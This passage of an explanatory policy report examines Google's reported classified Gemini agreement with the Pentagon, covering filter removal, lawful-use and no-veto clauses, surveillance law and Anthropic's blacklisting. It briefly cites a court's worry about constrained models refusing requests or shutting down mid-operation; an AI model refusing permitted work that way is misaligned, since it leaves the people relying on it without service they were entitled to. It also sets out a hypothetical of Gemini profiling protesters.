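Leaving the filters entirely to Google would raise a different problem. Khlaaf distrusts the Pentagon's wish for fewer refusals, but she also worries that private companies decide which guardrails constrain a state's military. An elected government has a better claim than a software company to decide how its army fights. The Intercept reports that she would rather have independent experts assess the risks than rely on the companies' own word. Her two objections are compatible, since an outside reviewer could approve the doctor's questions about nerve agents and challenge the removal of the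 personal-data filter, without giving Google the final decision on either.

### What a request would tell Google

A request to change a filter would give Google some of the visibility it otherwise lacks. If the Pentagon asked Google to let ID numbers through, the company would learn that someone planned to use Gemini on records about identifiable people. But it wouldn't learn who those people were, how many there were, or whether a judge had approved the search.

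Google would often learn less than that. The Pentagon might ask for every filter to be off when Google first installs the system, which would reveal nothing about any particular use. Or it might give a true but general reason, such as "intelligence analysis". One change could also affect thousands of later requests to the system, including some that nobody foresaw when asking for the change. And if the Pentagon can turn off the adjustable filters itself, Google would never hear about those changes.

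The July 2025 agreements allow mission briefings, where the Pentagon could tell Google more about why an office needs a filter changed. But the Pentagon would decide what was appropriate to share, and the Google employees who attended might not be free to tell the company's ethics reviewers what they heard.

The request could become a real check if the contract required a few things:

- The office would name the task and the legal authority for it in writing.
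- The change would apply only to that office and would expire unless the office renewed it.
- Google and an inspector outside the office would each keep a record.
- Google could decline, or at least refer the request to someone neutral.

The reported terms include none of these. They require Google to assist "at the government's request" and set no conditions on the request. OpenAI, by contrast, says it retains "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios. The Information's source may have left out a procedure for handling requests. Google's cleared engineers would presumably ask some questions before changing a live system, but these would mostly be about how to make the change work.

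GSA's March draft included some record-keeping. It gave agencies a formal channel for requesting changes to a system, and required vendors to notify the government within seven days of identifying a change that materially weakened safety guardrails. That notice protects the government from a vendor's unannounced changes, but not from weakened guardrails that the government itself requested, since it would already know about them.

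A written record would be useful even if Google had no right to decline. If an inspector general later investigated the profiling of the protesters, they could use the record to see who asked for the personal-data filter to be removed, when, and the reason they gave. Google's cleared staff could probably start keeping this record without changing the contract, as long as they stored it on a system approved for classified information.

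## Deference to lawful government decisions

Under two of the reported terms, the lawful-use clause and the no-veto clause, Google has little basis for refusing a Pentagon request to change a filter unless the planned use is illegal. How far these terms restrain the Pentagon depends on what the law forbids and on who decides whether a use is legal.

### How the two clauses work together

An official in the Pentagon's research and engineering office confirmed to the Washington Examiner that the agreement includes "lawful use" language, which makes this the best documented of the reported terms. Its exact wording is less certain, as The Information's source gave it as "any lawful government purpose", while Axios's source called it "all lawful use". The difference could matter because officials can pursue a lawful purpose by unlawful means. For example, they could try to catch a foreign spy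 by searching the homes of the spy's neighbours without a warrant, which is generally unlawful. A court would probably reach the same result under either wording, though, since a contract can't authorise officials to break the law.

For the same reason, the word "lawful" adds almost nothing to the limits that already bind the Pentagon. The clause mainly affects Google's own rules. A company's usage policy can forbid legal activities, such as producing pornography, and the Pentagon demanded to be "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (quoted in Toh and Ayoub, 2026, *The Business of Military AI*).

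The no-veto clause denies Google a right to "control or veto" government decisions, but Google may still ask questions, object or complain, as long as it doesn't disclose secrets. The clause covers only "operational" decisions, such as which building to strike or whom to investigate, and probably not whether to buy more computing power from Google. It also covers only lawful decisions, so Google hasn't agreed to defer to illegal ones.

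None of the reported terms gives Google a right to stop an illegal decision either. Google would have to find that right elsewhere in the contract or in general contract law. It would also have to learn of the decision, which it probably wouldn't. If a newspaper revealed an illegal search, the Pentagon could reply that its lawyers had approved it. American courts generally presume that officials acted properly unless there is clear evidence that they didn't, and most of the evidence would be classified.

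### Vetoing an operation and declining to supply it

Suppose the Pentagon is planning a raid and uses Gemini to translate intercepted messages. If Google cut off the service to stop the raid, it would be trying to veto a military operation, whereas never bidding for the work would only have been a decision about what to sell and to whom.

In February, Google used its freedom to decline government work when it left the drone-swarm contest after an ethics review. Tom's Hardware points out that it still went on to sign the classified agreement. The reported no-veto clause would not prevent Google from withdrawing from a future contest in the same way.

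The distinction is harder to maintain once troops depend on a product, because a supplier that leaves during a war may disrupt an operation even if it only wanted to end the contract. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* reports that the government used this concern against Anthropic, arguing that the military couldn't rely on a company that might withdraw its product at any time because of its views on AI safety. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the federal appeals court in Washington that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". Judge Gregory Katsas said it hardly mattered whether the worry was about the current model or the next one, because AI would be "totally different" three months later.

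Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that if the government doesn't trust a model, it can stop doing business with the company. That is a good answer before the military depends on the model. After that, a notice period would help, because a supplier that must give six months' notice can't stop a raid planned for next week by leaving. President Trump gave the Pentagon six months to remove Anthropic's models, which suggests the government thought changing suppliers should take about that long, though the work was still unfinished in September. The reported terms of Google's agreement don't include a notice period.

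### What the law rules out

At least five bodies of law could make a military use of Gemini unlawful. One is the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches. Officials looking for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant, which a judge may issue only if there is good reason to expect the search to find some. The amendment offers less protection once the government has obtained information legally, because courts have generally not treated analyzing that information further as a new search.

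The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, or FISA, governs much of the electronic surveillance that agencies carry out for foreign intelligence. It sets rules for intercepting communications and for making companies hand them over. Those rules mostly don't apply when an agency buys a database from a willing seller.

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, covers intelligence work more broadly, including collection abroad. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*, cites critics who say the order already permits some surveillance of Americans, because agencies collecting communications overseas can also pick up Americans' data. The order requires agencies to follow procedures approved by the attorney general when they collect information about Americans. The Pentagon's 2016 procedures treat information that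 anyone can buy as publicly available, so analysts can collect it more easily. A president can rewrite the order without Congress's approval.

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce domestic law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. Courts have mostly applied it to soldiers who directly take part in policing, such as by making arrests. Another statute lets the military give the police information it collects during its normal operations. An analyst could therefore argue that the military may send the police a list of names.

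The law of armed conflict governs strikes abroad. Commanders may attack only military targets, must take feasible steps to verify them, and may not cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. Lawyers judge these decisions on the information the commander had at the time. If Gemini wrongly identified a school as a weapons store and the commander had good reason to believe it, attacking the school could be a terrible mistake but not a crime.

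Toh and Ayoub argue that automating lethal targeting without enough human oversight may violate this law. But no treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons, and Directive 3000.09 is only the Pentagon's own policy. An officer who ignored the directive could face discipline, but the strike might still be allowed under a clause that permits "lawful" purposes.

### Who decides what is lawful

The analyst and their commander are the first to judge whether a use is legal, often with advice from a military lawyer. Difficult questions may go up to the Pentagon's general counsel or to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the rest of the executive branch and often stay secret. All of these people work for the government. A judge may never consider the question, because someone first has to discover the use and show that it harmed them.

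Google's agreement probably doesn't change this arrangement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in March that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used OpenAI's contract, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*. Nothing in the reported terms of Google's agreement suggests that Google has more say than OpenAI.

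Government lawyers can be wrong for years before anyone outside finds out. From 2006, a secret court that hears requests under FISA allowed the National Security Agency to collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. After Edward Snowden exposed the agency's programmes in 2013, the White House press secretary said they were "obviously" legal. Two years later, a federal appeals court ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* that Congress had never authorised the collection of phone records. A company that supplied software for the programme in 2010 under a lawful-use clause would have had no good way to challenge the government's interpretation, even if it had known about it.

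Secret interpretations are still an issue. In April 2026, the Justice Department gave Congress a classified opinion from the same court, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026). Senator Ron Wyden agreed to support a short extension of a surveillance law after the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee joined him in seeking the opinion's release. If a senator on that committee has to bargain for a ruling's public release, Google's ethics reviewers are unlikely to see every opinion the Pentagon relies on.

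Companies can also misjudge what "lawful" allows. When asked whether OpenAI's contract would let the Pentagon analyse commercially available data at scale, Katrina Mulligan, the company's head of national security, replied, "The Pentagon has no legal authority to do this." But a declassified 2022 report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had described the Pentagon's collection of such data. Wyden told The Intercept that the Pentagon had bought and analysed Americans' location and web-browsing data for years. If a specialist at a major supplier can get this wrong, other suppliers may also sign lawful-use clauses without realising what they permit.

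### Buying the protesters' location data

The phone-location records in the Ohio example come from a data broker, a company that gathers and sells personal information. Brokers get much of their data from phone apps, advertisers and cars. Pentagon agencies are known to buy from them. In 2021, The New York Times reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had bought location data that revealed Americans' movements. The Pentagon told Wyden that the DIA's lawyers had approved the practice.

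The Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant to get long-term location records from a phone company. According to the Brennan Center (2026), government lawyers think the ruling applies only when the government compels a company to hand over records, not when it buys them.

The U.S. Supreme Court changed the law on location data in June with *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a credit union robbery in Virginia had used a warrant to make Google identify phones within 150 metres of the building. The records came from Location History, a service that logged a phone's position about every two minutes. The Court held, six to three, that police conduct a search when they demand such records, even if the records cover only a short time. It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

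The police request in *Chatrie* closely resembles the analyst's query, since both ask who was at a particular place. If the Pentagon demanded the protesters' records from a phone company, it would now be much harder to argue that this wasn't a search. But the analyst's agency bought the records, and Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* notes that neither ruling decided whether buying location data is equivalent to demanding it.

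The government argues that buying location data is different from ordering a company to hand it over. A broker can refuse to sell, and it might seem odd to forbid the military from buying data that marketing firms may buy. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, reply that payment shouldn't make a decisive difference. The Court held that people keep a privacy interest in their location even when a company stores it, and most phone users never knowingly agreed to let a broker sell their movements to the government.

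*Chatrie* weakens the older argument that people lose their privacy rights by sharing data with a company, but it doesn't settle whether a government purchase of that data counts as a search. The opinion refers to police who "demand" information, which helps the government, but the Court's reasons for protecting the data seem to apply just as strongly when an agency buys it.

The legal position also changes as the analyst's work proceeds:

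| Step | Position under current law | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The agency buys phone-location records for Ohio | Agencies treat this as lawful, and no court has squarely decided the question | Whether the reasoning in *Chatrie* covers purchases |
| Gemini picks out the phones at the protest | No statute clearly requires a warrant to search purchased records | Whether this is a new search, and whether it serves a valid intelligence purpose |
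| Gemini finds where each phone spends the night and matches it to a name | Much the same | Whether records without names were ever anonymous |
| Gemini adds social media posts and web-browsing data to make profiles | No law specifically restricts this use of AI | Whether a full profile invades privacy even if each item in it doesn't |
| The agency keeps a file on the protesters | The Privacy Act of 1974 generally bars records of how people exercise their free-speech rights | Whether one of the act's exceptions applies |
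| The agency gives the file to police | The military may share some information, but soldiers generally may not make the arrests | How much help the Posse Comitatus Act allows |

The third step weakens another of the government's arguments. Laperruque and Ringrose report that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has defended its purchases by saying the data identifies phones by advertising codes instead of phone numbers. But a phone that is at the same house every night probably belongs to someone who lives there. Once Gemini has matched the phones to addresses and names, the codes no longer hide anyone's identity.

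The analyst would probably have the most trouble with the fifth step, because a list of people who attended a protest is a record of how they used their right to free speech. The agency might rely on the Privacy Act's exception for authorised law enforcement, but a military intelligence office would have to explain why it was doing law enforcement at all. If the office had a genuine reason to think a foreign agent was at the protest, it could defend a search for that person much more easily than a permanent file on everyone else.

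Google's lawful-use clause adds no protection at any of these steps, because it forbids only what the law already forbids. Google would have to rely on the separate sentence about domestic mass surveillance, which Alex Turner dismissed as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios.

The clause could become more useful to Google if the law changed. If the Supreme Court ruled that agencies need a warrant to buy location data, the contract would no longer permit the analyst's search, even if no one amended it. But that ruling could take years. Police obtained the *Chatrie* warrant in 2019, and the courts still haven't decided whether it was valid. Laperruque and Ringrose point out that secrecy also makes it hard to find a particular purchase to challenge.

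Google's position on location data is a little awkward. In July 2025 it began storing Location History on users' devices instead of on its servers, and it says it can no longer answer warrants like the one in *Chatrie*. Under the agreement Google signed nine months later, the Pentagon could use Gemini to analyse similar records from a broker.

### Changes to surveillance law in 2026

Section 702 of FISA let agencies require American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. Agencies also collected messages that Americans exchanged with those foreigners. The government had 349,823 foreign targets under the law in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

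Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reports that Section 702 lapsed on 12 June, after Congress failed to renew it before a recess. The surveillance continued because the secret court had approved it in March for a year. Before the lapse, Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* had explained why warnings that the programme would "go dark" were wrong. Using Gemini to summarise these messages could therefore still count as a lawful purpose, even though the law behind the programme had expired.

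Congress has long argued over whether officials should need a warrant to search this data for information about Americans. The FBI says its searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The overall fall supports the government's claim that internal rules can work. But these figures count only the FBI's searches, and they would be of little use if an AI system could examine thousands of messages in answer to one request.

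Supporters of Section 702 have been trying to restore it through the annual defence bill before a new Congress takes office. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme. The most prominent supporters include two Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Whether Section 702 would be restored was still undecided in mid-November.

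Several proposals would affect the Ohio example more directly:

- The SAFE Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Mike Lee, would stop agencies from buying personal data from brokers without a warrant. POGO's *FISA Reform Needs to Happen Now* lists it alongside a broader bill led by Wyden.
- The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would ban agencies from obtaining location data "in exchange for anything of value", as *End-Running Warrants*, a law review article, explains.
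- An amendment to the defence bill, filed with the House Rules Committee in June, would bar the Pentagon from spending money on AI for domestic surveillance that requires a warrant.

Either of the first two would make the agency's original purchase of the records unlawful without a warrant, so Google's clause would no longer permit the analysis. The defence amendment would do less, because it applies only where the Fourth Amendment already requires a warrant. If buying the records doesn't require one, the Pentagon could still pay for Gemini to analyse them. But the defence amendment would give Congress another way to enforce the constitutional rule, by cutting off funding.

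### The case for leaving decisions to the government

The government's case starts with democratic accountability. Voters choose the president and Congress, and Congress sets the military's budget and the laws it must follow. Soldiers who break those laws can face a court-martial. Google's executives answer to shareholders, and nobody elected them to decide whether a strike is justified. A company that could veto operations would be exercising public power without being accountable to the public.

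Companies are also badly placed to make these decisions. A commander may have intelligence that Google's staff can't see, and may have only minutes to act. A supplier could misjudge a threat or be protecting its business in another country. If each supplier had its own veto, the rules of war would vary with the software a unit used.

Military planners also need to know that a tool will work when they need it. Having several suppliers helps, but a unit in combat can't easily switch models because one company raises a new objection. Pentagon officials say they do not want to conduct mass domestic surveillance or use fully autonomous weapons, but they object to letting a private company have the final say.

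Some of the Pentagon's critics also distrust corporate limits. Heidy Khlaaf, who worries about companies setting guardrails for a state's military, told The Intercept that these are "determinations in warfare that are ultimately state obligations". She included the models' targeting recommendations among these determinations, so her objection applies to more than Anthropic's red lines. A company whose model helps choose targets influences the use of force even if it gives up any veto over how the military uses the model. Khlaaf's objection would fully support the Pentagon's position only if the state kept targeting decisions for itself, which means checking the model's recommendations carefully enough to reject bad ones.

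These are good reasons to keep Google from stopping a raid, but much weaker reasons for Google to accept every lawful use in advance. If the Pentagon had promised not to use Gemini to profile Americans from purchased data, elected officials would still have been in charge, because their own department would have chosen to make that promise. Governments often agree to limits in contracts, and they can go to another supplier if the limits are too strict.

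### What "lawful" leaves to trust

Critics of the lawful-use clause argue that the law was written when surveillance took far more work. An agency could buy records and pay people to study them, but it couldn't afford enough analysts to profile everyone in Ohio. AI removes much of that cost. Nolan quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying that the law "has not yet caught up" with AI.

The government can reply that Congress should update the law and companies shouldn't write their own version of it. That is right in principle, but Congress has considered the problem of purchased data for several years without solving it, and the Pentagon can use Gemini in the meantime. A supplier that declines to help profile people during that period doesn't stop Congress from deciding later.

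Secrecy also weakens the argument from accountability. Voters can punish a president for an unpopular war, but they can't judge a profiling programme they don't know exists. The case for deference is therefore stronger for a publicly acknowledged bombing campaign than for secret analysis of Americans' data. Even in war, the public may learn that a building was hit without learning that software had suggested it as a target.

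The Pentagon's internal checks matter more when outsiders can't see what it is doing, and some of those checks have weakened. Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon has sharply cut its department-wide efforts to test major weapons and assess the risk of civilian harm. A former Pentagon official who worked on military AI asked The Intercept whether a one-star general could report a serious abuse "without the Defense Secretary moving them around". The official spoke anonymously and gave no example, so the remark is only a warning. But a lawful-use clause depends heavily on people in the military being willing to tell their superiors that something is illegal.

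Before it signed, Google was still free to refuse work, like any supplier. It could have accepted the Pentagon's authority over every raid and strike while declining to sell Gemini for building profiles of Americans from purchased data. Anthropic's exclusion had shown that a supplier could lose business by refusing.

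## What a company can do if a limit is broken

Google gave up some of its freedom to refuse when it signed in April. Suppose one of its cleared engineers is repairing a classified server and finds the analyst's list of people who attended the Ohio protest, and Google's lawyers conclude that the contract excluded this use. The company could complain, stop helping, try to end the contract, sue or tell the public. Most of these steps require evidence that Google would struggle to get or to show to anyone.

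| Option | What Google must know | What it must prove | What secrecy prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline a project beforehand | What the project is for | Nothing | Uncleared reviewers reading the full description |
| Supply a more limited model | What the model can do | Nothing, unless the contract promises a particular model | Learning which abilities the users need |
| Complain | Enough to describe the use | Nothing formally | Cleared staff briefing most of their managers |
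| Withhold updates or staff | That the misuse justifies the cost | That the contract allows it | Explaining the decision to other customers and staff |
| Terminate | What happened and who approved it | A right to leave, or a serious breach | Collecting records of the use |
| Sue | The same, in more detail | A binding promise, a breach and usually a loss | Putting the evidence before a court |
| Speak publicly | Facts it is free to disclose | Nothing legally, though people may want proof | Describing the query or the operation |

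### Before deployment

Turning down a project is the simplest option, because Google doesn't have to show that anyone has broken a rule. In February, for example, it left the drone-swarm contest without accusing the Pentagon of planning anything wrong.

Choosing a more limited model is also easier before deployment, but only if the contract leaves the choice to Google. If the contract specifies a version of Gemini, a model that can only translate might not satisfy it.

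Google has also left military work at the end of a contract. According to Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, a legal analysis of how the Pentagon buys AI, Google probably had no right to cancel Project Maven when its employees demanded it in 2018. Instead, it chose not to seek follow-on work. Over the next three years, it won contracts to detect corrosion on Navy ships, support Air Force maintenance and provide cloud security to a Pentagon office, along with part of a large CIA cloud contract.

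Google evidently didn't lose its other military work by declining one kind. But in 2018 the Pentagon wasn't yet demanding "any lawful use" terms in every AI contract. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made that demand in January 2026.

### Complaints, updates and staff

Once Gemini is in use, the easiest step is to complain. The reported no-veto clause doesn't forbid complaints, but the engineer could discuss the list only with colleagues the Pentagon allowed to know about it. The official who received the complaint might also reply that the list was lawful and decline to discuss it further.

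Even asking about a model's use can count against a company. In its case against Anthropic, the Pentagon cited an executive's question to a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use. The Pentagon identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop it. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless relied on what appears to be the same episode. It said a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed.

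Google could apply more pressure by holding back the next version of Gemini or withdrawing its engineers, though neither step would stop the analyst. If the contract promises updates or support, the Pentagon could also accuse Google of breaking it.

Under an ordinary procurement contract, Google might have to keep working even if it were right about the protest query. Trope explains that the standard disputes clause requires a contractor to "proceed diligently" until the dispute is resolved. Commercial contracts seldom require this. Stopping work would also damage the company's past-performance record, which officials consult when they award new contracts.

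### How a dispute would be heard

The Contract Disputes Act of 1978 governs disagreements over most procurement contracts. Google would proceed as follows:

1. It would send a written claim to the contracting officer, the Pentagon official responsible for the contract.
2. The officer would decide the claim.
3. If Google disagreed, it could appeal to the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals within 90 days or sue in the US Court of Federal Claims within 12 months.

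A claim can seek an interpretation of the contract as well as money. Google could therefore ask whether "should not be used for" binds the Pentagon, even if the protest query had not cost it any money.

The Contract Disputes Act doesn't apply to other transaction agreements, the type Google signed in July 2025, so the parties write their own dispute process. It often starts with negotiation and ends with a decision by a senior Pentagon official.

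If that failed, Google could probably still go to the Court of Federal Claims, which can hear claims based on "any express or implied contract with the United States" under the Tucker Act. But the court's power to settle disputes that aren't about money comes largely from the Contract Disputes Act, so Google would find it harder to ask the court to interpret "should not".

An other transaction agreement could also help Google, because it lets a company negotiate a right to leave and avoid a duty to keep working during a dispute. Ordinary procurement contracts let the government leave for its own convenience but give the contractor no matching right.

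It is unclear which rules apply to the April deal. If it amended the July 2025 prototype agreement, it is probably an "other transaction" rather than an ordinary contract. If it extended a later agreement, it could be either, because section 4022 of title 10 of the US Code, which authorises the prototype agreements, lets the Pentagon follow a successful prototype with either type.

### Whether a court could stop the use

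Google would be more likely to win money than an order against the Pentagon, because the Court of Federal Claims mainly awards damages. The court generally can't order officials to stop doing something, except in disputes over how agencies choose their suppliers.

Damages compensate for a loss, and the protest query might not have caused Google one, because the Pentagon would have paid for the analyst's requests like any others. Google could argue that the episode had driven away customers or researchers, but judges often treat harm to a company's reputation as too speculative to compensate in a contract case. Google could win the case but receive almost nothing, and the analyst could still keep the list.

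Ordinary federal courts can order agencies to stop breaking the law, but they generally won't use such orders to enforce the government's contracts. In *Megapulse v. Lewis* (1982), the D.C. Circuit decided whether a claim was really a contract claim by looking at the source of the company's right and the kind of relief it wanted. Because Megapulse relied on a law protecting trade secrets, it could ask a district court to stop the Coast Guard from releasing its technical data. Google's objection to the protest query would rest on its contract. A copyright claim that the query was an unlicensed use of Google's software wouldn't help much either, since federal law limits such claims against the government to money.

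The protesters might have a better claim to an order, based on the Privacy Act or their constitutional rights. But Google generally can't assert those rights for them, and the protesters would first have to learn about the list. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and rights groups who brought it couldn't show that the government was intercepting their messages. Google's engineer might have the evidence the protesters need but be forbidden to give it to them.

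### The state-secrets privilege

The government can also keep evidence out of a lawsuit if disclosing it would endanger national security. The Supreme Court set out this state-secrets privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), in which the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash asked for the accident report. The head of the department must claim the privilege personally. A judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that the evidence would reveal military secrets, and may do so without reading it.

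Some cases continue with other evidence. Google might be able to argue about the meaning of "should not" without revealing any operation, and a judge can examine classified contract terms privately. But to show a breach, Google would need the analyst's queries, the list and perhaps the orders behind them. If the privilege covered those, Google might not be able to continue the case.

*General Dynamics v. United States* (2011) is a close precedent. The Navy cancelled a contract for the A-12 stealth aircraft, saying that the two contractors had defaulted. The contractors replied that the government had failed to share what it knew about stealth technology. The courts couldn't examine that argument without exposing secrets, so the Supreme Court left both sides where they had been when the lawsuit began, and neither could recover the money it was claiming.

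That outcome seemed fairly even-handed for a dispute over payments. In Google's case it would favour the Pentagon, which could keep using Gemini as before.

### Terms that could change the answer

The Information's source described only a few of the contract's terms. Others could give Google a better position:

- A termination clause might let it leave after a notice period without proving a breach.
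- A suspension clause might let its cleared staff pause service to one office while someone investigated.
- A dispute clause might refer disagreements to a neutral person with a security clearance.
- A fixed payment for each breach would spare Google from having to prove a loss.

The contract could also weaken Google's position, for instance by requiring uninterrupted service during a dispute or by ruling out damages. To use any remedy, Google would need a limit that binds the Pentagon. If "should not" is only advice, the analyst didn't break the contract, and even a generous remedies clause wouldn't apply.

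### Anthropic's refusal and the ultimatum

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best available evidence of how insisting on firm limits can hurt a company. In autumn 2025, while Anthropic was discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told it to remove all usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses", according to the Northern District of California's ruling. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that the law hadn't anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

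The Pentagon had worked under both bans for about two years. During that time it granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, exchanged draft contract language from December until early March. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if the two sides couldn't agree.

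At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said he had "many other vendors to choose from". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

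These threats are hard to reconcile. The military needs to remove a supply-chain risk from its systems, but using the Defense Production Act would have meant treating Claude as essential. The second threat also matters for Google's options, since a company that tried to leave might be ordered to keep supplying its model. Hegseth never carried out that threat, so no court has decided whether the act would allow such an order.

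Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. President Trump announced a government-wide ban at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline. Hegseth then declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even for unrelated work. He made the formal determination on 3 March.

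### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. It filed both cases on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, heard the case about section 3252 of title 10, a procurement law for the military's most sensitive computer systems. The federal appeals court in Washington heard the case about the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

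On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction that suspended the measures before her while the case continued. She didn't require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from lawfully switching to other suppliers. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war.

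Their final rulings, a month apart, also went in opposite directions:

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the statute covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Notice and chance to respond | Anthropic should have had them before the penalties | The Pentagon gave prompt notice and a fair chance afterwards |
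| Result | Struck down | Upheld, 2–1 |

The judges split partly because the statutes are worded differently, but they also disagreed about the Pentagon's motives. Lin pointed to a memo in which the Pentagon complained that Anthropic was "increasingly hostile" in the press. She also cited an email Michael sent on 4 March, the day after the designation, in which he wrote, "I think we are very close here." The email suggested that a deal was near, which was hard to square with treating Anthropic as an intolerable security threat.

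Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the D.C. Circuit majority's answer that the Pentagon acted only after Amodei refused its final terms. The majority noted that the Pentagon kept doing business with Anthropic throughout 2024 and 2025, although the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. Negotiations also continued after Amodei published an essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons.

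Both readings have some support, partly because Amodei announced his refusal in public, so the contractual position and the criticism came at the same time. The majority explains well why the Pentagon wanted another supplier, but less well why Hegseth needed to ban companies' unrelated dealings with Anthropic, one of the measures before Lin, or why his staff kept negotiating.

Neither ruling protects a company from losing a contract because it wants limits. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier, but objected to the penalties that went beyond that choice. Google could therefore have a claim if the Pentagon retaliated against it for speaking publicly about AI weapons, but it couldn't use the First Amendment to make the Pentagon accept a ban.

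### How the judges treated access and withheld service

Anthropic's inability to reach a deployed model mattered a great deal to Lin because, without a back door, the Pentagon could cite only its lack of trust in the company.

The appeals court did not need to find that a back door existed to rule for the Pentagon. Axios reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas told the lawyers to "forget about the concern about the kill switch in real time" and said the Pentagon would still have an unpredictable model. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

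In the majority opinion, Katsas and Rao relied on restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude before delivery, as well as the two contractual bans. The 2018 act covers the risk that someone may "sabotage" a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to "deny" or disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that this described hostile governments and other bad actors, not an American company that openly stated its terms.

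The majority disagreed. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the judges took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. Neither word required a bad motive, so the court looked at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". CCIA, a technology trade association, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but its account of the definitions quotes the opinion directly.

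Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the act to deal with "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She objected that the majority's definition makes a contractor a risk if it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. She concluded that the act didn't authorise the exclusion, so she didn't need to decide why the Pentagon had imposed it.

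Henderson has the better argument about the text. "Manipulate" appears in a list with sabotage, malicious functions and data extraction, and people don't usually describe an openly negotiated licence in those terms. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) likewise argues that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling even though Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

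Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the court's majority warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. This is a serious concern, because people could die if a model refused a request in the middle of a rescue, whether its developer was hostile or merely cautious. But the Pentagon tests models before using them and could have stopped buying Claude without excluding it from every contractor's military work.

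Only limits that Google can enforce restrain the Pentagon, but under the majority's reasoning such limits may count as evidence that Google is a supply-chain risk, which discourages Google from setting them. If Google trained Gemini to refuse searches for protesters' homes, or declined to supply the next version until the searches stopped, the Pentagon could say that Google was denying it the use of a product.

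Google could answer that it accepted the Pentagon's terms, which Anthropic had refused, and would only be invoking a sentence that the Pentagon had also signed. The act also requires a written finding that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. A polite complaint about one analyst shouldn't meet that standard. But *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority in Anthropic's case deferred heavily to Hegseth's judgement, writing that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the risks.

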